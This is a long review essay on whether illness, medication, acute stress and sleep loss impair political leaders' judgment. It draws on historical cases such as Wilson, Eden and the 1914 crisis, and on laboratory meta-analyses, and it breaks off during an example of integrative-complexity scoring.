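# How illness, medication and crisis stress impair leaders' judgment

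## What it means for a leader's judgment to be impaired

Some presidents and prime ministers have made decisions about war, peace treaties or the value of a currency while ill, medicated, drinking or short of sleep. Doctors, historians and political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how much this affected those decisions. Illness is common among leaders, and *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and the Establishment of Medical Impairment Panels* (Gilbert, 2017) names twenty-one US presidents who had serious physical illnesses. With so many sick leaders, many bad decisions will coincide with illness by chance, so it is hard to tell whether a leader's condition changed a decision or merely accompanied it.

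Impairment is a lasting or temporary loss of the ability to weigh information and choose, measured against the same person's usual ability. A habitually reckless prime minister who takes a reckless gamble while running a fever is therefore not obviously impaired. A badly impaired leader can also still be the best one available. The political scientist Rose McDermott (2011), in *Extensions on the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, argues this about Franklin Roosevelt, who was plainly ill and exhausted when he beat the younger and fitter Thomas Dewey in 1944. In her view, four hours a day of Roosevelt were worth more than sixteen hours of anyone who lacked his knowledge of the war and his relations with Churchill and Stalin.

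### Illness, treatment, stress and incapacity

Some illnesses, such as stroke, damage the brain directly. Others affect it through fever, pain or broken sleep, and many do not affect judgment. Polio paralysed Franklin Roosevelt's legs more than a decade before he became president, but it is not thought to have impaired his thinking.

Treatment can also impair a leader's judgment, sometimes more than the illness does. When Donald Trump caught COVID-19 in 2020, his doctors reportedly gave him dexamethasone, a synthetic steroid that acts like the stress hormone cortisol. McDermott, in *Trump's COVID-19 diagnosis and presidential illness*, worried more about the steroid than about the symptoms. She quotes a review of such drugs that found severe psychiatric reactions in nearly 6% of patients and mild to moderate ones in about 28%. The most common effects of a short course are euphoria and hypomania,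 a state of unusual energy and confidence that falls short of mania. Stopping the drug typically causes fatigue, irritability and depression. McDermott thought Trump's sudden reversals over a relief bill in Congress strongly suggested that the steroid was affecting him. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because about two in three patients have no such reaction, and she doesn't compare the reversals with the way Trump bargained when he was well.

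Acute stress, the bodily and mental response to an immediate threat or demand, lasts minutes to hours and can occur in healthy people. This makes it harder to compare a sick leader with healthy colleagues during a crisis, because the colleagues are under stress too.

Incapacity is impairment so severe, or so defined in law, that the leader cannot carry out the duties of the office. Some cases are clear, such as when George W. Bush handed his powers to his vice president for a few hours in 2002 and again in 2007 while he was under anaesthetic for a colonoscopy. Other cases are harder to judge. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution covers a president who is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office", but its drafters did not define "unable". The law-review note *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning* recounts that the delegate John Dickinson asked the Constitutional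 Convention of 1787 how far the word "disability" reached and who was to judge it, and got no answer. Most of the disputed cases in history fall short of incapacity, because the leader was worse than usual but still working.

How much illness impairs a leader's judgment also depends on the task. The New York Review of Books (1971) reprinted two estimates Dwight Eisenhower gave of his own capacity after his 1955 heart attack. He thought that in the first week he could not have dealt with anything like the Lebanon crisis of 1958, which called for "the concentration, the weighing of the pros and cons". But he had no doubt that after the first forty-eight hours he could have decided whether to retaliate if enemy bombers had been on their way. The two remarks may be consistent, since a rapid choice between prepared options is less demanding than a week of balancing allies and risks. Still, it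 is uncomfortable that he felt surer about the decision with the worst possible consequences, and that he was the only judge of his fitness.

A sick leader can still have good judgment. The illness may not affect the brain, or the leader may make the decision when symptoms are mild. Experience may also make up for lost stamina. Abraham Lincoln had long bouts of depression and led the United States through the Civil War. The psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi goes further, arguing that mental illness helped some leaders in crises, a claim that Reason's *Mad Enough to Lead* calls "semi-convincing".

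### From L'Etang to Owen

The modern literature more or less begins with Hugh L'Etang, a British doctor and specialist in industrial health, who published an article on sick statesmen in the medical journal *The Practitioner* at the start of 1958. He began with the ill health of Eisenhower and of Anthony Eden, who had resigned as British prime minister a year earlier, after the Suez crisis. The New Zealand newspaper *The Press* printed long extracts in *Fitness For The Job* (1958). L'Etang wrote that some politicians whom the public blamed for failing to stop the dictators of the 1930s were "sick men rather than sinners", and extended the argument to Woodrow Wilson, to Roosevelt at the Yalta conference and to two ministers in Britain's post-war government.

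L'Etang had stronger evidence for Wilson than for Neville Chamberlain. Wilson had a stroke in October 1919 that paralysed one side of his body. Chamberlain had an abdominal growth, which surgeons operated on after he resigned as prime minister in May 1940, but L'Etang only raised the possibility that it was already having effects in late 1939. L'Etang conceded at the end that the extent of the harm was a matter of opinion, then wrote of these men's efficiency that "it was significantly affected there is no doubt whatever." That certainty may be justified for Wilson, but the evidence L'Etang gave for Chamberlain doesn't support it.

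The Spectator (1958) answered within days. It described the exercise as a macabre party game and made two objections that still hold up. Eden's ministers were collectively responsible for Suez, so his illness was not solely to blame. And Chamberlain's conduct in the "phoney war", the quiet months after September 1939, matched what he and his colleagues had always done. The magazine did accept that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary from 1945 to 1951, had stayed on far too long. Clement Attlee, Bevin's friend and the prime minister who kept him in office, disagreed. He said that Bevin was suffering intensely but that it had not affected his judgment.

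L'Etang turned the article into a book, *The Pathology of Leadership*, in 1969. John Rowan Wilson (1969), in *Invalid power*, read it as a horror story but pointed out that nobody had worked out what the criteria for fitness should be or who should set them. The New York Review of Books accepted that very sick men had run great affairs, but found L'Etang's account of the effects "inevitably speculative" because no one can run a controlled experiment on a head of government.

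Two books from 1993 were more careful. *When Illness Strikes the Leader*, by Jerrold Post and Robert Robins, grounded the subject in political psychology, and an article they published the same year studied the disabled leader together with his inner circle. In *Ailing, Aging, Addicted*, the neurosurgeon Bert Park (1993) warned against "medical reductionism", or treating disease as the main or only force behind a leader's conduct. He had made this mistake himself in an earlier book when he diagnosed Adolf Hitler with epilepsy, a diagnosis he now doubted.

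According to UC Santa Barbara (2008), her university at the time, McDermott took up the subject after reading Post and Robins, who had concentrated on domestic policy. She wanted to look at foreign policy. At about the same time, David Owen, a physician who had been Britain's foreign secretary, published *In Sickness and in Power*, a survey of ill heads of government over a hundred years. In *Psychiatry and politicians*, Gerald Russell (2011) identifies four themes in Owen's work: how much a leader's ill health matters, how often leaders hide it and so get worse treatment, what might be done about it, and a condition Owen named "hubris syndrome".

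Hubris syndrome is a change that holding power brings on and that tends to fade once power is gone. Owen and a co-author listed fourteen behaviours, among them excessive self-confidence, contempt for others and use of the royal "we". A diagnosis needs at least three, including at least one of the five that are not also standard criteria for personality disorders. Words like "excessive" make the criteria hard to apply. In *Mental states and political decisions*, Lawrence Freedman (2011) asks how anyone can tell when self-confidence becomes excessive, and he suspects that people judge by the result. Margaret Thatcher's enormous gamble over the Falklands in 1982 succeeded, but had it failed, writers would still be debating her recklessness.

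### Five questions for any case

A case for impairment has to get past the objections that the Spectator and Freedman raised. Five questions help:

1. Is there good evidence of the condition or the drug?
2. Was it active when the leader made the decision?
3. Did witnesses at the time see a change from the person's usual conduct?
4. Did healthy colleagues favour the same course?
5. Could the leader act alone?

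Evidence of a leader's condition is often thinner than confident biographies suggest, especially for mental illness. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025) note in *Mental incapacity in high office* that psychiatric information about leaders has typically emerged in retrospect or unofficially, or remains uncorroborated. The timing of a fever or an injection is easier to establish than that of a slow disease such as Chamberlain's.

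Witnesses matter because leaders are poor judges of their own impairment. Patients may not notice it while it lasts, and fatigue, like alcohol, weakens self-criticism. Leaders' later explanations may also be excuses. Samuel Hoare, the British foreign secretary, had suffered several blackouts in 1935 and was on his way to a rest cure in Switzerland that December when he stopped for disastrous talks with Pierre Laval, the French premier, about Italy's attack on Abyssinia. Hoare said afterwards that overwork might have put his judgment "out of gear". He may well have been right, but overwork is also one of the most respectable excuses a politician can give.

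If healthy colleagues wanted the same thing as a leader who was ill, the leader probably shared their reasons, and less of the decision needs to be explained by the illness. This evidence is not conclusive, because the leader, if well, might have talked them out of it. The consequences of impaired judgment also depend on whether anyone can check the leader. A cabinet can stop or dilute a bad idea. Under sole authority, one person can legally order an act, such as a US nuclear launch, without anyone else's consent, so even a brief lapse can lead directly to action.

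An invented case shows that the first two answers settle little. A prime minister has a kidney infection. Her doctor's notes record a temperature of 39.5°C and a dose of codeine at seven in the morning, and at nine she chairs the meeting that closes the country's border. The illness and timing are certain, but the minutes show her asking her usual blunt questions. Two healthy ministers had been urging closure in writing for a week, and the cabinet, whose vote the law required, approved it eleven to two. A biographer could accurately write that a feverish leader shut the border, but there is little evidence that the fever or codeine impaired her judgment. If she had instead opposed closure until that morning, snapped at officials who had never seen her lose her temper, and signed the order alone against all their advice, the case for impairment would be far stronger, even with the same temperature.

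Even strong evidence that a leader's judgment was impaired does not show that the impairment decided the outcome. On the morning of 17 June 1815, the day before Waterloo, Napoleon was in a great deal of pain. He slept late, stayed in his tent and lost contact with the Prussian army, which was quite unlike the way he had commanded in earlier years, and he answered to nobody. Park's chapter on Napoleon still credits Wellington's resourcefulness and patience with deciding the battle.

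### McDermott's claim that illness acts predictably

Most of this literature examines one leader at a time. In *Presidential Leadership, Illness, and Decision Making*, McDermott (2007) claims more generally that illness brings "specific, predictable, and recognizable shifts" in attention, time perspective, cognitive capacity, judgment and emotion, and that these shifts affect impaired leaders systematically. She develops this argument through four US presidents: Wilson, Roosevelt, Kennedy and Nixon.

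Time perspective, or how far ahead a person looks and how much weight they give the future, is the least obvious item on the list. Freedman's example of the last Shah of Iran is a fair illustration. In 1978 the Shah was secretly dying of cancer while protests spread. Freedman thinks the illness made him anxious about his legacy and unwilling to start a civil war, so he wavered between reform and a crackdown and carried out neither. But Freedman also doubts that the Shah had any good options left by then, and traces the crisis to years of poor decisions, some of which the Shah made while he was healthy.

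If the shifts are predictable, leaders with the same condition should move in roughly the same direction. But three bereaved leaders in McDermott's own 2011 article reacted differently. In her account, Calvin Coolidge never functioned as well again after his son died in 1924, and Woodrow Wilson turned unusually aggressive towards Mexico after his wife Ellen died in 1914. Lincoln lost a son in 1862 and remained an extraordinary president.

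The Wilson example has further problems. American forces landed at Veracruz in April 1914 and Ellen Wilson died in August, so Wilson would have had to be grieving before her death. He also sent troops to Haiti in 1915 and into Mexico again in 1916, after he had remarried, which weakens McDermott's argument that intervention was out of character for him.

McDermott replies that biology works only together with circumstances and that no single factor explains complex behaviour. This is sensible, but a prediction that depends on the person and the situation must specify both beforehand, or any outcome will fit it. Park makes a similar point about drugs. Eden and Kennedy both took amphetamines, but he warns that the same drug need not produce the same reaction in different people.

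Two other findings would count against her. One is that healthy leaders under equal strain show the same shifts, in which case the crisis explains them. Freedman thinks this likely enough to insist that the baseline should be ordinary decision-making, with its time pressure, poor information and office politics, rather than an ideal version. The other is that a simpler explanation fits the facts. Russell attributes Kennedy's improvement between 1961 and 1962 to better medical care, while Freedman says Kennedy had learned to question his advisers.

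A fairer test than either man's reading would be to give historians the record of a leader's decisions without the medical details and ask them to mark the weeks when the leader's judgment worsened. If those weeks did not cluster around the illnesses, that would weaken the claim that illness impaired the leader's judgment.

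## What acute stress and lost sleep do to one person's decisions

Experiments can include a comparison group, which the histories of sick leaders lack. A psychologist can put half of a group of volunteers under stress, or keep them awake all night, and compare their choices with those of the other half. The effects of acute stress are modest and uneven. Stress makes it somewhat harder to hold several things in mind and to change approach, but the evidence that it makes people reckless or impatient is weak. Lost sleep has a larger effect, at least on attention.

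### How the body responds to a threat

The body reacts to a threat in two main waves, and the first starts at once. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to fight or flee, speeds up the heart and prompts the adrenal glands to release adrenaline into the blood. Cells deep in the brain release noradrenaline, a related chemical that raises alertness.

The second wave is slower. A chain of hormones from the base of the brain prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins. Cortisol frees up energy and passes easily from the blood into the brain. There it acts on the amygdala, which helps detect threats; the hippocampus, which is needed for memory; and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Some of its effects are quick, while others work by changing which genes are active in a cell and can last for hours. So a prime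 minister who learns of an attack at 9:00 will be in different bodily states at 9:05, 9:30 and 11:00.

The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten's *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function* (2009) gives the standard account of how this affects thinking. The prefrontal cortex keeps information in mind and holds back impulses, and it works best with moderate amounts of noradrenaline and dopamine, another chemical messenger. Under stress the brain releases much more of both, and the excess acts on different receptors and weakens the connections between prefrontal cells within minutes. The amygdala and the regions that run habits become stronger, so quick and practised reactions replace slow deliberation, which is useful when a car swerves towards you. But most of the evidence for the steps inside the cells comes from monkeys and rodents, and it doesn't show how much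 worse a stressed person's decisions will be.

### Easterbrook and the narrowing of cues

An older theory is based on behaviour. In *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior* (1959), the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook reviewed earlier experiments and argued that arousal reduces the number of cues, or pieces of information that could guide behaviour, that a person uses. People first stop using cues that don't matter, and their performance improves. If arousal keeps rising, they start to miss cues that do matter, and their performance falls.

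This explains why the same level of stress could help with one task and harm another. A guard watching a single gate for an intruder can safely ignore the weather and the conversation behind him. A president deciding whether to retaliate for an attack has to think about allies, the enemy's next move, the law and whether the first report came from a reliable source. As attention narrows, the president will miss something important much sooner than the guard will.

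Easterbrook's idea is hard to refute because arousal has no agreed scale, so anyone can explain a stressed person's good performance as mild arousal and a bad one as too much. But it does make one fairly definite prediction, that moderately stressed people should get better at ignoring distractions.

### Holding things in mind and changing course

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, is the main summary of the human evidence. It combines 51 experiments with a total of 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the abilities to hold information in mind, shift between ideas and suppress impulses, and they depend heavily on the front of the brain. The experimenters usually caused stress with one of two tests. In the Trier Social Stress Test, volunteers give a speech as if at a job interview and then do mental arithmetic aloud, in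 front of a panel that shows no reaction. In the cold pressor test, volunteers hold a hand or forearm in icy water.

| Ability | Example of a task | Effect of stress (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Say whether each letter matches the one heard three letters ago | −0.20 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sort cards by a rule that keeps changing | −0.30 |
| Ignoring distractions | Respond to one item and disregard its neighbours | −0.21 |
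| Stopping an action | Hold back a key press when a signal appears | +0.30 |

Here g is the gap between the stressed and unstressed averages, measured in units of the typical spread between people. A g of −0.20 is a small drop, putting the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. The drop was larger on demanding tasks. For working memory tasks, the effect was −0.30 under a heavy load and −0.05 under a lighter one, and the smaller effect could easily have been zero. More severe stressors also impaired performance more. Shields and colleagues estimated that the effect in a carefully controlled experiment with a heavy load would be about −0.52, or roughly the 30th percentile.

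The results for heavy and light loads are what Easterbrook would have expected. But stressed people became worse at ignoring distractions, when Easterbrook would have expected them to improve. A possible explanation is that stress draws attention to whatever stands out, whether or not it is useful. A stressed leader might fix on the most vivid report of the morning even if it's the least reliable.

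The evidence on flexibility comes from only six experiments with 280 people. The split between ignoring distractions and stopping actions is also disputed. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that the review had put several tasks in the wrong category, such as repeating a list in order, which Dang counted as a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's had less support. If Shields is right, a stressed leader could still be able to hold back a rash order while losing track of one of the options.

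Cortisol is probably not the only cause of these effects. People whose cortisol rose more under stress did not do worse. When experimenters gave volunteers cortisol as a drug, it had no measurable effect on flexibility or on ignoring distractions. It harmed working memory at first and improved it after a little over an hour, whereas the harm from stress grew with time. Even 10 milligrams, a small dose in such studies, raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does. Judging how a steroid affects a president, in a case like Trump's in 2020, therefore requires studies of the drug, because experiments on stressed volunteers provide little evidence about it.

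### Knowing when you are right

A leader who makes more mistakes under stress could compensate by double-checking doubtful decisions, but only if they know which ones are doubtful. Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, tested this ability in Chile. They put 120 students through the mock interview and measured cortisol in their saliva. A year later they brought back 27, nine each with a high, medium and low cortisol response. In each of 320 trials, the students saw two brief displays of striped patches, decided which contained a patch with stronger contrast, and rated how sure they were.

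All three groups were right about 83% of the time, and their average confidence was about the same as their accuracy. But the high responders' confidence was a less reliable guide to which of their answers were right. On a scale where 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones and 1 means it separates them perfectly, the low responders scored 0.78 and the high responders 0.68.

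The paper's title says that stress impairs this kind of self-knowledge, but the study's design can't establish that. The experimenters didn't stress anyone before the second session, and the only stress they added was to arrive halfway through and announce a problem with the responses. They compared people who tend to react strongly to stress with people who don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A later experiment, *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, comes closer to showing a cause, because volunteers took cortisol as a drug and showed a similar loss. Together the two studies offer some support for the view that leaders are poor judges of their own impairment. The loss is also hard for colleagues to notice, because the person doesn't become boastful or visibly unsure.

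### Risk

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016), in *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty*, combined 32 datasets on 1,829 people and found a small overall shift under stress towards riskier and less profitable choices (0.17, on much the same scale as g). The shift came from tasks in which chasing big rewards loses money in the long run, where the effect was 0.26. In other tasks it was practically zero.

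Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, describe two explanations that Starcke and Brand gave for riskier choices under stress. Stress may change the release of dopamine so that people give more weight to large, immediate rewards and less to possible losses. Or it may weaken executive control, so that people choose unsystematically without considering all the options. In the second case, people make more mistakes that look like risk-taking in these tasks, even though their appetite for risk hasn't grown.

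In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, Mulay, Doehring and colleagues (2025) studied the first few minutes after stress, before cortisol peaks. Forty young adults did mental arithmetic in a brain scanner. In the stressful version, the sums were harder, the time limit was always shorter than the person's average response time, and a bar on the screen showed how badly they were doing. Immediately afterwards, they chose between a certain payment and a gamble worth the same on average. They gambled in 37% of choices after the stressful version and 41% after the easier one, so stress made them slightly more cautious.

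The scans showed that a part of the prefrontal cortex used for working memory was more active during the stressful sums and less active during the choices that followed. This fits Arnsten's account reasonably well, but the researchers had predicted more activity after stress because they thought people would need extra effort to decide. Hard sums are also tiring, so the drop could reflect mental fatigue as much as fear. Both options were worth the same, so the shift made the decisions neither better nor worse.

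Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, ran a larger and more careful experiment and found no effect. They tested 120 people on two days, about five days apart. Each day, participants submerged one arm to the elbow in near-freezing or lukewarm water for three minutes, and later made 150 choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. Some of the choices paid out real money.

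The researchers pointed out that most earlier studies had only counted how often people gambled. Someone may gamble less because they dislike uncertainty, because losses hurt them more, or because they are choosing less consistently. To separate these, they fitted a model with three numbers to each person's choices:

- Risk attitude, ρ (rho). A gain of x dollars has a subjective value of x to the power ρ. When ρ is below 1, the second $10 is worth less to the person than the first $10.
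- Loss aversion, λ (lambda). The model multiplies the value of a loss by λ. With a λ of about 2.2, an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 is slightly unattractive, although it makes money on average.
- Consistency, μ (mu). The higher it is, the more reliably the person picks whichever option they value more.

Stress changed none of the three measures. Risk attitude was 0.92 with or without it, loss aversion was 2.19 under stress and 2.22 otherwise, and consistency was 25.8 under stress and 25.9 otherwise. The method could detect changes, because it found a difference between the two days. On the second day loss aversion rose to 2.57 and consistency to 34.3, whether or not the person had been in cold water, so having done the task once before had a larger effect than stress.

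The threat of electric shock, a different stressor, gave a similar result. In *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015) gave 83 people a gambling task and warned them during half of it that they might get a shock at any moment. People usually gamble more when a choice is worded as a loss ("lose £8 out of £10") than as a gain ("keep £2 out of £10"). These volunteers gambled 54% of the time with the loss wording and 37% with the gain wording. The threat made them more anxious and sped up their choices between gains, but it didn't change how much the wording affected their decisions.

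### Patience

McDermott's list of the effects of illness includes a change in time perspective. To test whether stress also makes people think only of the present, researchers usually offer a choice such as €20 now or €40 in a month. They assume that the present value of a delayed reward is A/(1 + kD), where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. For someone with a k of 1 per month, €40 in a month is worth €20 today.

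Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, combined 11 experiments with 1,097 people. The average effect was −0.18, in the direction of impatience, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.57 to 0.20, so the data fit anything from a moderate increase in impatience to a small decrease. Without one outlying study, the average effect was −0.03 (interval −0.17 to 0.11), which makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

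An earlier meta-analysis, from 2014, found a moderate to large link between stress and impatience. Most of its studies did not put anyone under stress, and some just asked people how stressful their lives were. People with little money tend to have more stressful lives and also more reason to take cash today, so such a link doesn't show that stress causes impatience.

### Why the results conflict

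The type of task explains some of the disagreement. If stress mainly weakens working memory and flexibility, it should do the most harm in tasks where people have to remember past outcomes and work out that a tempting option is a bad one. It should do little harm when both options are on the screen with their exact odds, as in Sokol-Hessner's experiment. Starcke and Brand's results fit this pattern.

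Timing is a second possible explanation. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which people avoided risk 5 and 18 minutes after the stress began but took more risks at 28 minutes, when cortisol peaked. Mulay's volunteers, who chose almost immediately, were also cautious. In Sokol-Hessner's study, the choices began about 15 minutes after the cold water and went on for 23 minutes, so an early shift toward caution and a later one toward risk could have cancelled out. But timing doesn't explain everything. *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues, 2016) tested 26 men two hours after a mock interview and again found caution, though only about gains and only when the gamble and the safe option were worth the same. One experiment on patience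 in the 2024 meta-analysis found no effect either immediately after stress or 20 minutes later.

The type of stressor may matter too. In Starcke and Brand's analysis, psychological stressors such as the mock interview had a small effect on decisions (0.19), while physical stressors such as cold water had a smaller effect (0.09) that could have been zero. The two null results that used cold water and electric shocks may therefore apply less to a leader who fears humiliation or defeat.

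Some researchers look to differences between people, but these findings are hard to believe. Buckert and colleagues stressed 55 of their 75 participants and found more risk-taking for gains only in the 26 whose cortisol rose clearly. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* reports riskier choices among people whose cortisol rose less. Some studies find that stress makes men bolder and women more careful, some find the opposite for men, and others find no difference. Small studies that divide their participants into even smaller groups will produce many results like these by chance alone.

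Experiments offer some support for historians' claims that stress made a leader lose track of alternatives or stick to a plan after the facts had changed, but much less for claims that it made a leader reckless.

### What a lost night does

Sleep loss most clearly impairs attention. Julian Lim and David Dinges, in *A meta-analysis of the impact of short-term sleep deprivation on cognitive variables* (2010), found a large effect on lapses in simple attention (an effect size of about 0.8, roughly four times that of stress on working memory). Accuracy on reasoning tests barely declined. This could mislead a tired leader's staff, because someone who can still follow an argument may seem fine.

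In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten trained, highly motivated volunteers play a realistic marketing game, once during 36 hours without sleep and once with normal sleep. Sleep loss did not affect their results on a test of critical reasoning, but their play in the game collapsed after 32 to 36 hours awake. They repeated decisions that had stopped working and struggled to grasp that the situation had changed. Ten people is a small sample, but each person's play was compared with their own play after normal sleep, and the game is closer to a leader's work than a key-pressing test.

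Paul Whitney and colleagues later tested this failure to update more directly in *Feedback Blunting* (2015). They had people learn by trial and error which numbers to respond to, then reversed the rule without warning. The thirteen rested people adjusted, but the thirteen who had been awake for 55 hours mostly did not, even though they received feedback that they were wrong.

Lost sleep also seems to affect risk more than acute stress does. In *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation* (2006), William Killgore and colleagues gave 34 people a card game in which two of the four decks pay large wins but lose money overall. When rested, the players learned to avoid those decks. After two nights awake, they drew from them more and more as the game went on. This could be another failure to learn from feedback. Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues also found a change in preference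 in *Sleep deprivation biases the neural mechanisms underlying economic preferences* (2011). After one night without sleep, volunteers shifted from guarding against losses to seeking larger gains in gambles whose odds they could see.

There is less research on how lost sleep affects communication. In *Sleep deprivation affects speech* (1997), Harrison and Horne found that people who had missed a night's sleep came up with fewer words, tended to get stuck in one category of words, and read aloud with less expression. For a leader, the trouble finding words matters more than the flat voice, because an ally on the telephone may misunderstand what the leader means.

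Leaders are more likely to sleep too little for weeks than to go two nights without sleep. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues studied the effects of sleep loss on 48 healthy adults. Those who spent six hours or less in bed each night for 14 nights performed as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, but rated themselves as only slightly sleepy.

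### From volunteers to leaders

Most of the people in the stress experiments were students in their early twenties, while heads of government are often in their sixties or older. Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*, found 22 studies of healthy people with an average age of at least 60, and these don't show that older people suffer more. Working memory was slightly better under stress (0.16, with an interval that just included zero), and there was no clear effect on other executive functions. In two studies, stressed people more often had a word stuck on the tip of the tongue. In the few experiments on risk, stress made older people more cautious or made no difference. These studies are too few to show that age protects anyone, but they are a reason not to apply the results for students directly to a president of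 seventy.

A bigger problem is that experimenters usually exclude people who are ill or taking medicines, so that neither affects the results. That would rule out almost every leader in L'Etang's and Owen's books. A fever or a sedative might double the effect of stress or leave it unchanged, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

Experience could either reduce or worsen the effects of stress on a leader's decisions. A mock job interview that stresses students may have little effect on a prime minister who has faced hostile journalists for thirty years. If stress pushes people towards practised responses, a veteran also has better ones to fall back on. These help when the new problem resembles old ones, but when it doesn't, they may be wrong, and the veteran will have more trouble abandoning them than a beginner would.

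In laboratory studies, the stress usually has nothing to do with the decision. For example, someone takes an arm out of cold water and then chooses between small sums of money. In a crisis, the leader is afraid of the decision itself. According to one widely held theory, which Shields and colleagues discuss, stress directs attention to information about the stressor. A leader might then study the immediate threat more closely than usual and think less about what happens next month. Forbes and colleagues note that none of their 11 experiments could test this, because the source of the stress was unrelated to the choice in all of them.

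Finally, volunteers usually have to remember everything themselves and decide alone. A leader has written briefings, officials who keep track of the options and colleagues who can point out that the facts have changed. These can substitute for the abilities that stress and sleep loss seem to weaken most, but only if the leader listens and the advisers aren't equally frightened and tired.

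## How international crises narrow the thinking of leaders and advisers

In an international crisis, advisers are often as frightened and tired as the leader, and researchers cannot test anyone's memory. Political scientists and psychologists therefore study what leaders and officials wrote and said at the time. Before many wars, leaders wrote more about time, saw fewer options for themselves and acknowledged fewer sides of the question. It is much less clear that fear caused these changes, because real deadlines, rigid military plans and decisions already made can produce the same patterns.

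### Inferring stress from a distance

In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the political scientist Alexander George (1986) lists fast or flustered speech, body tension, irritability and withdrawal as possible signs of acute stress in a leader, but doubts that any sign works for everyone. He suggests looking at the decision process instead, in one of two ways. A researcher can list the tasks that a good process requires, such as gathering information and comparing options, and see which ones the government did badly. This identifies failures but not their cause, since rivalry between departments can produce the same ones. Alternatively, the researcher can look for changes in thinking that stress tends to cause, such as considering fewer options.

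Most studies of real crises use content analysis. Trained readers, called coders, count or score statements of a chosen kind in letters, telegrams and speeches. The researchers usually infer stress from events, because they have no direct measure of it.

### The documents of 1914

The best-known study covers the weeks between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914 and the start of the First World War. In *The 1914 Case*, Ole Holsti (1965) used published collections of government documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. He divided 27 June to 4 August into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text, so the later periods are much shorter. He then tested whether the periods from 29 July onwards ranked higher than the earlier ones on measures such as how often leaders treated time as a factor in their decisions.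 Coders reading the same passages agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In a later summary of the results, quoted by George, Holsti wrote that as stress increased, the number of messages rose enormously, and leaders often ignored or rejected information that didn't fit what they expected or wanted. They wrote more about time pressure and focused more on immediate consequences than on distant ones. They also thought that they and their allies had few options, and fewer each day, while the enemy was fairly free to choose.

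This last belief is dangerous when both sides hold it. Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote that he "must" mobilise because Russia had, and told Tsar Nicholas II that the Tsar could still avert disaster. If each ruler thinks only the other can stop the war, neither will try very hard to stop it.

But some of these results need no psychological explanation. Time really was running out in the last week of July, and mentioning a deadline more often as it approaches is not a sign of impairment. Options were also limited. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When the Kaiser wanted to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. Staff officers had fixed these plans before the stress of that July.

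Leaders may also claim to have no choice as a way of putting pressure on the other side. Holsti considered this and found much the same results in the most private documents, including the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams, as in the rest. Bluffing is therefore less likely to be the main explanation.

Herwig raises a more serious challenge in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, arguing that small groups of men in each capital deliberately chose war for political ends. Holsti himself cites an earlier writer, Theodore Abel, who thought that governments decide to fight after careful calculation, long before the fighting starts. If this was true of 1914, leaders had already made up their minds when they wrote in the narrow language of late July, and the stress of that week can't explain their choice.

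Some mistakes in the crisis do look like inattention. On 25 July the Tsar approved a list of forces to mobilise and added the Baltic fleet in his own hand, and none of his ministers pointed out that this was a hostile act towards Germany. The Kaiser took it as a threat and refused to leave his fleet in Norway. But this happened four days before the period that Holsti compared with the rest, so even here it is hard to say how much stress contributed.

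Simplified reasoning is also common outside crises. In *Strategy Choices of Foreign Policy Decision Makers*, Gallhofer and Saris studied Dutch documents from the beginning of the war and drew the arguments as decision trees, with a branch for each option and its possible results. The choices best fit a version of "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for taking a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. George lists satisficing among the ordinary aids politicians use for any complicated decision, so its use in August 1914 is not evidence of panic.

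### Scoring how many sides a leader sees

Integrative complexity is a score for how many sides of an issue a text recognises and how far it connects them. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain the method. Coders give each paragraph a score from 1 to 7:

- 1: the writer sees only one side.
- 3: the writer accepts that at least two views or aspects are legitimate but doesn't connect them.
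- 5: the writer connects them, for example by describing a trade-off.
- 7: the writer uses a general principle to explain how the connections themselves work.

The even numbers are for passages in between. Researchers pick at least five paragraphs at random for each person and period and average their scores. New coders have to practise until their scores correlate with an expert's at 0.85 or higher.

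Suppose that a neighbouring country has closed a strait. A prime minister who scores 1 might say:

"They closed the strait because they want to ruin us. There is nothing to discuss. Our ships will sail on Friday."

The same prime minister could announce the same policy at about level 5:

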